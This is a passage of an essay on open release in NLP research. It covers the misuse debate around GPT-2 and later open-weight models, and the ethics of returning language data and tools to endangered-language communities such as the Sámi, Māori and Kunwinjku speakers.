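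The most common reason for not releasing code is the work involved. Cleaning up code takes weeks, and universities promote people for papers and grants. Pedersen answers that the work is hard mainly because researchers leave it until somebody asks. If one member of the team acts as a demanding, naive client from the start and insists that the program be easy to install, the extra work is small. The team also benefits, because a new student can download the program, repeat the published experiment and start extending it the next day.

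That is a good answer about preparing a release, but a weaker one about maintaining it. The software a release depends on keeps changing, and users keep reporting bugs after the grant ends. Authors who only want others to be able to check their paper can publish the code once and say they will not support it. A school that relies on a spell-checker needs ongoing maintenance, which somebody has to pay for.

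Some researchers withhold their work because they fear rivals, though this is probably the reason they are least willing to put in writing. Pedersen phrases the thought as "why would I just give it away?" and replies that hardly anyone will spend years rebuilding a program they can't obtain, so private work has few users. Standard open licences also let authors keep their copyright, and most users are happy to give credit.

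The reply works better for programs than for data. Someone might spend three years transcribing recordings, only for a larger group to publish the obvious experiments on them within weeks. A licence that requires credit doesn't prevent this, but delaying the data's release would, and authors can name a release date in the paper. The wish for a head start doesn't justify keeping the data private permanently.

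### Misuse and the staged release of GPT-2

People are unlikely to do much harm with a spell-checker, but a fraudster could use a program that speaks in the voice of a well-known elder to deceive the elder's relatives. Researchers disagree about who would be to blame. According to Solaiman, about half of NLP researchers think developers are responsible for what others do with a system they have released.

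Computer security has a longer history with this problem. Lent and colleagues describe its usual practice, in which a researcher who finds a weakness tells the company, gives it time to fix the weakness and then publishes. They favour open code where appropriate, because most people defending systems have limited resources and can help one another by sharing. But attackers read the same publications, and Lent and colleagues quote a finding that attackers had exploited more than half of widely exploited weaknesses within a day of disclosure.

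The best-known case in NLP of withholding a release for fear of misuse is still GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released a paper, some code for generating text and a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full size. OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss what to do.

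OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model nine months after announcing it. Meanwhile, it gave four research organisations early access to the larger versions. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums known for disinformation and hate. They found some people discussing misuse but nobody doing it, and most of these people seemed to lack the skill. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had died down by mid-May. OpenAI's caution had therefore probably attracted some of the attention it was meant to avoid.

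When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its other findings were less reassuring. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next smaller model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI did not consider good enough to use alone.

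We can't tell from these reports whether the delay was worthwhile. The lack of known misuse could mean that withholding the model worked, or that there had been little danger to begin with. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The final release shows only that OpenAI had found no reason to wait longer.

### What the critics said

In August 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

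Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, took the worry about misuse seriously but disagreed with withholding the model. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Zhang argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, because knowing about a virus does not protect anybody from it, whereas deceptive ones lose much of their power once people know about them. In Zhang's view, Photoshop did not ruin society because everyone learned that photographs can be faked. GPT-2's samples also seemed to Zhang too confused to be dangerous. One of OpenAI's chosen examples described the same unicorns as having a single distinctive horn and as having four. Zhang allowed that a short delay might make sense, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

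*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The comparison with Photoshop seems weak, since a forger had to edit each photograph, while a language model can write thousands of messages unattended. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

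Gokaslan and colleagues made the practical objection to withholding GPT-2 by rebuilding it. Two master's students who had never worked on language models did this with about $50,000 of computing, starting from another group's published code. They released the result before OpenAI released its own full model, arguing that many others could do the same and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Withholding GPT-2 had thus slowed down honest researchers, who had to pay to train it again, but had not kept it from anyone with a moderate budget.

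### Release practice since GPT-2

OpenAI hoped its experiment would be a useful test case for developers of more powerful models, but in the next few years many of them released less. Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later joined Hugging Face and reviewed releases made from 2018 to 2022. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay fairly open, while large companies usually kept their most powerful ones closed or offered them only as an online service. An online service lets the developer watch for abuse, cut off users and charge money. Because a developer could choose it for either safety or commercial reasons, outsiders can't easily tell which decided the matter.

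Developers who publish weights now try to measure the danger beforehand. For OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before the model was released, then compared it with other models. Testing before release is better than watching forums for misuse afterwards, because no one can recall published weights.

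Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar procedure for the company's Inkling models, with additional tests by four outside organisations. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of the open models already available. A weakness of this standard is that risk can build up over many releases, each only slightly riskier than the last. The company itself considers the comparison necessary but not sufficient.

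On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek set out a written policy that bases decisions about releasing a model's weights on how the model compares with existing ones. According to Guancha (观察者网), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek may publish the weights after routine checks if the model is weaker than the best open model in every area of risk. A model that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis. If it matches the best models of any kind, DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights. By the next day, the policy was no longer on DeepSeek's website.

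In 2019 OpenAI decided by itself whether to restrict access to a model, but governments have since become involved in such decisions. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and that its chief executive told staff the government would approve access customer by customer.

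Withholding a model still seems mainly to delay the spread of its capabilities. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. That gap is shorter than the nine months for which OpenAI held back GPT-2.

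## The duty to return resources to a language community

The general arguments for open release are about what researchers owe other researchers, taxpayers and the public, and don't single out the people whose language went into the work. Hämäläinen ends a 2021 paper by wondering why NLP researchers find it acceptable to keep code, data and models to themselves. Hämäläinen adds that the problem is "even more severe" with endangered languages, because others may see it as appropriating from a vulnerable group "purely for the sake of academic merit".

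Hämäläinen gives the point two sentences and does not argue for it. The wording is also cautious, since withholding could look like appropriation without being wrong. An argument for the stronger claim, that withholding wrongs the community, might go like this:

1. The material came from the language community.
2. The researcher gained from it.
3. The community got nothing it can use.
4. The community is vulnerable.
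5. Anyone who gains from a vulnerable group's material and leaves the group with nothing usable takes unfair advantage of it.
6. So a researcher who withholds the results from the community wrongs it.

The first four premises are mostly factual, and whether they hold varies from project to project. The fifth is a moral principle, and other NLP researchers hold a similar one. *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?* (2022), a paper on Cherokee, argues that research that brings a community no knowledge, information or benefit is no different from the "taking" of Indigenous knowledge in past centuries.

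### Checking the facts

The first premise, that the resource came from the community, is safest for recordings, which would not exist without speakers. It is less clear for a set of grammar rules, because a linguist writes them, though usually after learning the grammar from speakers. It can be false for text from the web. Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethical Question*, cite a survey of 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages of the far north, only seven of which had native speakers among their authors. Some of the other authors may be descendants who are learning the language, and they belong to the community too, but an article by a foreign hobbyist did not come from the community.

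Researchers gain papers, degrees and jobs. They may gain less than they would from work on English, since research on endangered languages is, according to Hämäläinen, hard to publish at the larger ACL conferences, where reviewers look for record scores. The argument holds as long as researchers gain something, whatever their motives, so it does not require Hämäläinen's "purely". A linguist who loves the language and has worked on it for twenty years can still leave its speakers without a copy of the dictionary.

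Taken literally, the third premise is often false, because speakers may have received wages, training or a copy of their own recordings. Some get only a promise of future benefit. *Building Better* (2024) reports appeals suggesting to contributors that their work would help speakers of the language and that this should be payment enough. A researcher who recruits people this way and then withholds the results from the community breaks a promise, which is wrong whether or not the community is vulnerable.

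Some endangered language communities may be less vulnerable because they have strong institutions. In Ufa, the staff of the Bashkir Encyclopedia showed Hämäläinen a great many specialised encyclopedias, which they had written themselves rather than translated. Such an institution can probably protect its own interests when dealing with a visiting academic. The fourth premise is more convincing when a community depends on one researcher, because nobody else works on the language or because the speakers on the tapes have died.

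### What makes a gain unfair

Philosophers have mostly discussed the fifth premise in terms of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them, or using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, but most agree that people can be exploited without ending up worse off.

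Alan Wertheimer called such cases mutually beneficial exploitation. In a standard example, a hiker is lost in the desert without water, and a seller demands $1,000 for a bottle. The hiker survives and is glad to have paid. Both are better off than if there had been no sale, but the hiker is worse off than if the price had been fair.

Suppose a linguist pays villagers a day's wage to record stories, earns a doctorate from the recordings and leaves no copy behind. The villagers are slightly better off than if the linguist had never come, but they may still have got much less than they should have. The third premise can therefore be weakened to say only that the community got less than a fair share.

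A fair share is hard to define. Requiring an equal split of the gains gives absurd results. If a hiker must buy something to survive and values survival at $1 million, nearly all the gain from the sale goes to the hiker, who by that standard would be exploiting the seller. Similarly, a community might value a dictionary far more than its author values the paper about it, but nobody would accuse the community of exploitation.

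Wertheimer proposed judging whether an exchange is fair by the price people would agree on in a competitive market, with no undue pressure and both sides equally well informed. No such market exists for recordings of Skolt Sámi, but we can ask what the villagers would have demanded if they had known what the recordings were for and could have chosen among several linguists. They would almost certainly have asked for a copy, which costs the linguist next to nothing and might be worth a great deal to the villagers. It is less clear that they could have got a phone app with ten years of maintenance, because that would cost more than many research grants.

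A common objection to this duty is that linguists have no obligation to study a language at all, so studying it, paying people and returning nothing can hardly be worse than staying at home. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of those who work on exploitation doubt it. The claim also applies only when both sides benefit and consent and nobody else is harmed, and many language projects do not meet these conditions. Elders who give up weeks of their time and get nothing have not benefited. Other people can lose out if a funder turns down the next project because somebody has already "done" the language.

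Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how the victim became vulnerable. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, without which the exploiter would have gained less. Robert Goodin thinks the source of the vulnerability is irrelevant. Steiner's view can support the argument when a language declined because the state punished children for speaking it at school. If it declined because speakers moved to the city for work, only Goodin's view clearly does.

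Benjamin Ferguson adds that someone exploits another person only if they believe their gain wrongs that person, or are negligent in not believing it. A student who left tapes in an attic in 1975 might have had an excuse. That excuse is weaker now that researchers can read in the CARE principles and many other publications that they should return Indigenous data.

### Whether it is appropriation

Hämäläinen used the word "appropriation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* gives the usual meaning of cultural appropriation as outsiders taking or using the cultural products of insiders. James O. Young, who defended much of this practice in *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts*, thinks outsiders exploit a group by profiting from its culture only if the group has a property right in it. On this view, using another people's songs might be no more exploitative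 than using mathematics, which nobody owns.

Gutmann (2026), in *‘Cultural Appropriation’*, is more sceptical still and considers the whole idea incoherent. Gutmann argues that everyone has a right to borrow from other cultures, so gaining from it is legitimate unless something specific makes the gain unfair, such as the oppression of the people borrowed from. White American musicians profited from blues and jazz while violent discrimination kept Black musicians from having big careers, and Gutmann thinks the wrong was the discrimination. But even Gutmann thinks that borrowers who don't acknowledge their sources very often do something objectionable.

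A language is especially hard to treat as property, since anyone may learn one and speakers are often pleased when outsiders do. If Young and Gutmann are right, a researcher who studies Skolt Sámi has taken nothing from anyone. This does not refute the argument, because a particular recording or word list can have an owner even if the language does not.

*Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?* (Matthes, 2016) argues that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss objections to cultural appropriation. It links these objections to epistemic injustice, in which people are denied credibility because of who they are. In later work, Matthes argued that appropriation is wrong when it worsens or displays the oppression of a group. Applied to languages, this would give a largely non-financial reason to care about researchers withholding resources. If the only good dictionary sits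 on a professor's computer, journalists and ministries will ask the professor, rather than the speakers, about the language.

Young (2021), in *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts*, was not persuaded by Matthes. But Matthes's approach helps explain why Hämäläinen, a Finn, thinks researchers owe more to speakers of Skolt Sámi than to speakers of Finnish. Carnegy-Arbuthnott, in *Cultural Appropriation and Group Ownership Claims*, argues that groups can have ownership claims over a cultural style, but that these arise from oppression and not simply from having created the style. If the same is true of language, the Skolt Sámi could have a claim on a Skolt Sámi corpus that Finns do not have on a Finnish one.

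The theory of appropriation is an awkward basis for Hämäläinen's complaint, because it is mainly about outsiders using what belongs to insiders, whereas Hämäläinen objects to outsiders keeping what they have made. The concept of exploitation fits this complaint better. Some objections to appropriation even count against releasing resources. Nguyen and Strohl argue in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* that a group may ask outsiders not to use its practices for much the same reason that a couple may ask friends not to use their pet names for each other. Publishing the group's stories would worsen the problem of unwanted use by outsiders.

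### From return to open release

The argument's conclusion is that the community lacks something it should have, and the remedy is to provide it. A copy of the recordings on a server in the village would be enough, as would a corpus closed to outsiders, like the one the computational linguist Steven Bird has described. The six steps don't require the researcher to put the recordings online for everyone.

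Publishing a language community's material without asking the community could repeat the first researcher's wrong, because thousands of strangers could then also gain from the material without giving anything back.

To get from return to open release, the argument needs another premise. There are at least three candidates:

- The community wants the material to be public.
- Open release is the only practical way to get the material to the community, for example because its members live in many countries.
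- Open release would benefit the community more than a private copy would.

Language communities differ in what they want from research on their language. *Indigenous rights in, over or to research?*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Trosterud, Linda Wiechetek and Maja Lisa Kappfjell, describes several positions. Some communities oppose any research on their language by outsiders. Others welcome research but want to keep the data, and still others would publish every text for anyone to build models on. Opinions also differ within communities, so one speaker's enthusiasm is not enough to establish what the community wants.

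Reaching speakers abroad is a plausible reason for open release when a community is scattered, but it usually doesn't justify an open licence. A website with a login can reach those speakers as well as a public download can.

Hämäläinen gives some support to the third. In Hämäläinen's experience, dictionaries and similar files for endangered languages contain more mistakes because fewer people look at them, and authors stop noticing errors in their own work. Publishing a word list lets strangers find its mistakes and lets a company add the language to its keyboard without negotiating. These benefits are real for dictionaries and spell-checkers, but much smaller for an elder's account of a family quarrel, which has no mistakes for strangers to correct.

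### Published text and benchmarks

Many projects collect newspapers, laws and web pages without contacting any speakers, so there is no deal between researchers and the community that could be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem using the example of Urban Outfitters, which sold clothes with Navajo patterns while many people in the Navajo Nation lived in poverty. The company gained from a vulnerable group that could not reasonably consent, which is often considered enough for exploitation, but it may not have been transacting with the Navajo people at all.

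When a spell-checker or translation system is built from published text, the community already has the text but lacks the tool. *Plurification in/of language technology* (2026) argues that builders owe the community something in this case too. It says that most NLP systems depend on language taken from public discourse, online platforms and community speech, with little recognition for the people who produced it. It calls for revenue sharing and stronger norms on consent, compensation and community ownership.

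The case for such a debt depends a good deal on scarcity. One English novel makes no noticeable difference to a model trained on trillions of words. A South Sámi novel of 60,000 words would be about 3% of the South Sámi text that the developers in Tromsø have collected, and its author could reasonably ask what was made with it. Even then, the first debt is to the author rather than to the community as a whole. The duty to return resources therefore seems weaker for published text than for recordings, though not absent.

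Benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare systems, raise a different difficulty. A team might pay speakers to label 2,000 sentences as positive or negative, publish the file under an open licence and report the scores of twelve models. The team has withheld nothing, but a teacher has no use for the labelled sentences, so the third premise is as true as if the team had kept the file.

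Returning resources therefore has to mean more than handing over what the project made. *Not always about you* (2022), which draws on work with Karuk and Cayuga, two Indigenous languages of North America, recommends developing technology in consultation with the community and making sure its language workers can use the result. It also suggests that fieldworkers train young community members to document the language. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, likewise want NLP researchers to pay more attention to how they work with Indigenous communities, and not only to artefacts removed from their context. A project that produces only a benchmark could still train two community members to run a recording archive.

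### Reasonable availability or fair benefits

Medical researchers have argued about the same problem for decades. When a drug company from a rich country tests a treatment in a poor one, the participants may never be able to afford it. One proposed rule would require the sponsor to make a treatment that works "reasonably available" to the host population after the trial.

Critics consider this rule too strict because many useful studies, such as a survey of how a disease spreads, do not test a product. They also consider it too lenient, because a cheap supply of one drug may be a poor return for a population whose participation earned the sponsor large profits. The alternative is to require "fair benefits", which can take other forms, such as clinics, jobs or training for local scientists.

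*The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited*, by one of the approach's originators, traces the idea to a workshop that bioethicists from the US National Institutes of Health organised in Malawi in March 2001. It argues that approval of a study should not depend on a guaranteed supply of the product, because research can meet a country's health needs in other ways. It also answers critics who consider the approach inconsistent or too vague to use. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, describes the dispute over reasonable availability as unsettled.

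In NLP, reasonable availability would mean giving the community the code, data or model itself, while fair benefits would require giving it something worth having, whether or not that is the same resource.

| What the project made | Under reasonable availability | Under fair benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of elders | A copy for the community | A copy, and perhaps help with running an archive |
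| A spell-checker | The program, free or at a low price | The program, with updates for as long as the funding allows |
| A benchmark | The file, which few speakers can use | Something else, such as wages, training or a keyboard |
| A commercial speech recogniser | Access to the product | Possibly a share of the revenue as well |

The fair benefits standard handles benchmarks better, but it is easier to evade. A team that wants to keep its corpus to itself can run a one-day workshop and call that the benefit. The reasonable availability standard is cruder, but an outsider can check whether the community has the files. For recordings, it seems sensible to require both, because copies are easy to make and a workshop can't replace a recording of someone's grandmother.

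Bioethicists also disagree about how much history should affect what researchers owe for a single study. In *Fair benefits in international medical research*, Arras (2004) accepted that host populations are owed fair benefits, but rejected the view that exploitation is only a matter between the parties to one study. In *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research*, London (2005) criticised the whole debate for avoiding broader questions of social justice, and wanted to link research ethics to the social causes of ill health.

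A similar disagreement is possible about languages. Two postdoctoral researchers with a small grant cannot make up for a century of hostile schooling. But if they consider only their own project, they may overlook that elders agree to poor terms because no school or ministry has ever offered them anything better.

The closest parallel may be bioprospecting, the search for valuable products in plants and other natural resources. *How Should the Benefits of Bioprospecting Be Shared?* (Millum, 2010) discusses a case in which research and development went ahead without the knowledge of the San, an Indigenous people of southern Africa. Millum observes that it seems obvious Indigenous people should receive something, but that this intuition needs a robust defence before anyone can put it into practice and enforce it. Hämäläinen's two sentences arguably need the same kind of defence.

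### The position of the Sámi developers

Wiechetek and colleagues belong to a group at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, in Tromsø, that builds spell-checkers, grammar checkers and translation programs for the Sámi languages. The group does this at the request of the communities and together with them. Their main example is South Sámi, which has at most about 500 speakers in Norway and Sweden and is the mother tongue of one of the authors.

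In the unethical case they describe, a developer takes valuable data for free, perhaps without saying where the data came from, uses them to make a tool, and sells the tool back to the community, whose members cannot modify it. Members of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe have made a similar complaint about the Lakota Language Consortium, which sells textbooks.

It is wrong for a developer to use a community's texts without paying for them and then charge the community for the resulting spell-checker. Charging would be ordinary business if the developer had paid the writers, and using the texts for free would be defensible if the tool were also free. The buyers may still be better off with the tool than without it, which makes this a good example of Wertheimer's mutually beneficial exploitation. The ban on modification adds a practical problem, because the people most likely to notice a wrong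 word form are not allowed to correct it.

Wiechetek and colleagues give three basic conditions for ethical use. Developers should make beneficial tools together with the community, credit the owners of the data, and make the tools freely available to everyone in the community. Elsewhere in the paper they add further requirements:

- Language experts from the community evaluate what the system produces.
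- Developers check who wrote each text and how well, and separate original writing from translations.
- Anyone who reuses a corpus keeps to the agreements under which its makers collected it.
- Answers in the language reflect what insiders want to know. A South Sámi reader who asks about the South Sámi area is more interested in families and reindeer-herding districts than in a tourist's list of place names.

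The basic conditions include free tools for the community and do not mention anyone else, but in practice the group gives its tools to everybody. Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues (2024) report in *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* that the Sámi tools have open licences and that translators, teachers and software companies use them widely.

Since at least 2006, UiT and the Norwegian Sámi Parliament have been building SIKOR, a collection of Sámi texts. The public part is mainly official documents. The rest is closed because it contains copyrighted work, which the developers had to negotiate for with publishers, broadcasters, newspapers and individual writers. The newspaper *Ávvir* donated every issue from 1996 onwards. Most writers were willing to share their work as long as the developers used it only to make tools and did not publish it in full.

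Visitors search SIKOR through Korp, the interface that Hämäläinen criticised for making Nordic corpora worthless to NLP researchers. The criticism is fair from an outside researcher's point of view, but releasing the closed texts would break the Tromsø group's promise to the writers, and the next newspaper would probably refuse to share its texts. Although the group withholds part of the corpus from the public, it gives the writers tools in return, which is a good answer to the charge of appropriation.

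The arrangement also depends on who asked for the tools. According to Moshagen's *Developing Language Technology Tools for Low-Resource Languages*, the work began in 2004, when the Norwegian government funded a Sámi Parliament project to give the Sámi languages a digital future. An elected body can say what it considers a fair benefit, which makes the idea of a fair benefit much less vague. Many language communities have no such body, so researchers working with them cannot simply copy the Sámi model.

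### The evidence from small corpora

Wiechetek and colleagues also have a technical reason for involving the community: the available text is scarce and full of mistakes. The spelling figures below come from a 2014 survey, and the sentence figures come from SIKOR.

| Language | Text collected (million words) | Misspelt words | Sentences containing a misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sámi | 2 | 9.02% | 13.4% |
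| Lule Sámi | 1.18 | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Inari Sámi | 3.16 | Not given | 5.0% |
| North Sámi | 35 | Not given | 9.4% |
| Icelandic | 2,700 | 0.65% | Not given |

At 20 words to a sentence, the 2014 figures amount to an average of about two spelling mistakes per South Sámi sentence and one per eight Icelandic sentences. The two South Sámi figures are hard to reconcile, because if 9% of words were misspelt, far more than 13.4% of sentences should contain a mistake. The survey and the corpus may cover different texts or count different things. On either figure, South Sámi text still has many more mistakes than text in a large language such as English, where Wiechetek and colleagues estimate from a quick sample that fewer than 1% of sentences have a misspelling.

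Many South Sámi texts copy Norwegian or Swedish patterns, mostly for historical reasons. South Sámi got its written standard only in the 1970s. Most of the people who wrote the collected texts learned the language at school, for a few hours a week, and many of the texts are translations that follow the Norwegian or Swedish original too closely. In good South Sámi, the sentence for "I have red trousers" literally means "mine are red trousers", but many people copy the Scandinavian pattern and use a verb that means "own". A model that learns the most frequent pattern will pick up the copied one, and its output may then end up in the next model's training text.

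More text would help, but South Sámi has hardly any speakers to write it. The smallest corpus that Wiechetek and colleagues knew had produced a usable large language model was Icelandic, and it was more than a thousand times the size of the South Sámi corpus. They estimate that 700 speakers would have to write nonstop for ten years to produce enough text for a basic model.

They also tested a translation system from the University of Tartu on a Guardian article about a protest in Oslo. The protesters wanted two wind farms demolished that the Norwegian government had itself described as a violation of human rights. The South Sámi translation made it sound as if the government had accused somebody else of violating human rights. A reader who relies on the translation and can't check the English original would believe the opposite of what happened.

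This was one article and a system from 2023, so it is not evidence of how well current models write South Sámi. But it shows that releasing a model can do harm as well as good. A team that trains a translation model on scraped text and publishes it to benefit the language's speakers may have returned nothing of value, and may not know this if nobody on the team can read the output.

### When members of the community withhold

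Karaitiana Taiuru objects when Māori, and not only outsiders, withhold language resources. In the blog post *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru calls Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in the digital colonisation and commercialisation of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Taiuru complains that the Māori who created terms for Android phones and Samsung printers do not share them, so other people cannot adopt them. An online Māori dictionary charges its users, and the people who wrote hundreds of earlier dictionaries had already made a business of the language. According to Taiuru, nobody speaks out about this until it threatens a Māori-owned business.

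Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, accused the translation company Lionbridge of digital colonisation. Responding to the dispute, Taiuru praises Te Hiku's work for the language but points out that the broadcaster had a conflict of interest, since both organisations wanted to digitise te reo Māori. Taiuru argues that no person or tribe owns the language, and neither do the Māori people as a whole. It is an official language of New Zealand, and the 2018 budget provided just under $99 million to promote Māori language and culture, not counting what the state spends on teaching the language.

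The argument about exploitation explains at least part of this complaint. The theory of appropriation cannot, because no outsider has taken anything. A Māori company that collects new words from speakers, sells them to a phone manufacturer and keeps the list private has gained from the community's material and left other speakers without it. The duty to return resources applies to members of the community as well as to outsiders.

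A dictionary that is sold is a harder case. Its authors may have worked on it for years without a salary, and sales at a modest price could be the only funding for the next edition. If the dictionary was publicly funded, speakers have a good claim to read it for free, because they have already paid for it through their taxes.

Taiuru does not conclude that everything should be public. In the same post, Taiuru describes speech recognition and automatic translation of te reo Māori as colonisation, whether Māori or outsiders build them, but later says that nobody can colonise the language. Taiuru's objection is strongest for recorded voices and draws on a traditional story in which Māui traps his aunt Hine-Roriki's voice in a calabash, uses it to call the wind and refuses to give it back. Taiuru takes this as a warning that people who let someone record their voice can never get it back or control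 who will use it or for what.

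## Why a community may refuse open release

Taiuru's warning about the stolen voice applies to every recording, but most of all to those put online for anyone to use. Researchers who take recordings away and build careers on them may be taking unfair advantage of the speakers, and an open release lets everybody else do the same. Some researchers and language organisations conclude that openness can itself be extractive, even when those who release the material mean well and earn nothing from it.

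### Bird's guided tours in Kabulwarnamyo

In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird (2024) makes this case with a corpus that people may use only in the village where Bird recorded it. Bird, of Charles Darwin University, had worked for about thirty years on technology for endangered languages, including software for recording and preserving them. In 2017 Bird came to Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, to help with language work in the school and the ranger programme. For five months of the year, visitors can reach the settlement only by light plane. Kunwinjku, the main language of the area, has about 2,000 speakers.

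Bird once asked a ranger, Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, to come and do "language work", using a Kunwinjku verb for ceremonial labour. The rangers burst out laughing. They had seen two people drinking tea and drawing in notebooks, and they considered that time off.

Guided tours suited the village better because residents already gave them to visitors, partly to keep newcomers safe and stop them disturbing a sacred site. Bird walked the same route with eight guides and stopped at the same 18 places, including a spring, a pandanus grove, the helipad and the founder's grave. The guides described each place in Kunwinjku. The tours last from six minutes to more than 23 and total 1 hour 40 minutes 53 seconds. Bird transcribed them all after repeating phrases aloud for Guymala to correct. Bird also guided Guymala around the circuit in English, and Guymala kept the recording on a phone to learn how to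 give the tour in Australian English.

Bird calls the corpus "not stand-alone". When a guide in the pandanus grove talks about making baskets, the listener has to see which leaves the guide means. Bird also deliberately left the content incomplete, so a newcomer playing a tour on a phone while walking the route still has to ask somebody who lives there. Bird concludes that nobody can meaningfully use the corpus anywhere else.

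This is true of a person learning the language, but less so of a machine. A developer could train a speech recogniser on 100 minutes of transcribed Kunwinjku without ever seeing a pandanus tree. And if the tours were useless elsewhere, releasing them would do little harm. Bird's argument about consent is the better reason for keeping them private.

### Consent to unknown uses

Before each tour, Bird told the guide that newcomers would listen to the recordings on phones, in the village, to learn about the place and how to behave there. Guides were not to reveal secret knowledge, could stop at any time, and would earn the standard rate for cultural work. Bird wanted the guides and the community's leaders to understand how people would use the recordings, and saw no way to guarantee that understanding except to keep the corpus private, with no use outside the community.

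A community may refuse open release on the grounds that people can give informed consent only to uses someone has described to them. An open licence lets anyone use a recording for anything, including purposes that do not exist yet, so no researcher can describe all the uses in advance.

Recordings can come to be used in ways far from their original purpose, as happened with Haida, a language of Alaska and British Columbia with fewer than ten fluent speakers. Áljuhl, whose English name was Erma Lawrence, recorded short Haida phrases in 1974 and a few more in 2003. About 30 minutes of them are on a public website for learners. In *Towards low-resource text-to-speech generation for Indigenous Pacific Northwest languages*, Alper, Basu and colleagues (2025) used those 30 minutes to build a program that turns Haida text into speech, a use nobody could have asked Lawrence about in 1974.

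People can agree to uses they don't foresee, as novelists do when they publish. Bird's argument allows for this, but a researcher who wants such broad agreement has to ask for it explicitly, and describing a language lesson is not enough. Bird offered the guides a private corpus, and they were enthusiastic. Bird doesn't report asking them about a public one, so it is unclear whether they would have refused it.

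### Reproducibility and the three waves

Bird acknowledges that researchers trained in present-day NLP will not recognise the work as NLP, because nobody can reproduce it, scale it up or generalise it to other places. Bird presented this closed corpus at an ACL meeting whose special theme was open data.

Bird's defence is that these standards belong to one period of the field. In the first wave, from the 1960s to the 1990s, NLP researchers wrote rules and treated language as a code. In the second, which continues today, they train statistical models and treat language as data. Bird hopes for a third, "Relational NLP", which would treat language as something people do together in a particular place. Open, portable data are an ideal of the second wave, which the third would replace with local ownership of language. Bird calls the question of how NLP can grow without open data "second wave thinking".

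That reply is not enough on its own, since anyone with private data could claim to be following a new paradigm and stop answering questions about reproducibility. For example, readers have only Bird's word that everybody enjoyed the tours.

It is more convincing for the languages Bird has in mind. About 500 of the world's 7,000 languages have institutions behind them, with standard spelling and formal education, and Bird sees plenty of work for ordinary NLP there, including on neglected dialects of English. People use the other 6,500 or so mostly to talk to one another locally, and use a language such as English with outsiders. Bird thinks speech recognition and machine translation should serve those shared languages. The boundary between the two groups is blurry, though. South Sámi has few speakers, but it has a written standard and is taught at school. Even Kunwinjku recently got a standard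 spelling, which Bird says made people less confident about writing because they now knew there was a correct way but did not know it.

### Copies, derived models and inherited faults

If a guide in Kabulwarnamyo changes their mind about a recording, Bird can delete the file from a few phones. After an open release, the researcher can take down the original but not other people's copies or the models trained on them. The sure way to remove a recording from a model is to retrain the model without it. Anyone who had adapted that model for another purpose would also have to start again, and most of them would never learn that a speaker had objected. Alper and colleagues cite research showing that speech models can retain enough of a voice to identify the speaker, which is easier in a small community.

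A community that keeps its recordings closed this year can publish them next year, but once it has published them, it cannot close them again. Waiting is therefore usually safer while its members are undecided. The exception is when waiting would also cause a permanent loss, because the tapes are decaying or the last people who could transcribe them are in their nineties.

Communities that published material years ago for learners and relatives now face uses they did not plan for. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), an article about the Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence, describes data extraction for large language models as a problem for all digital archives and open-source projects.

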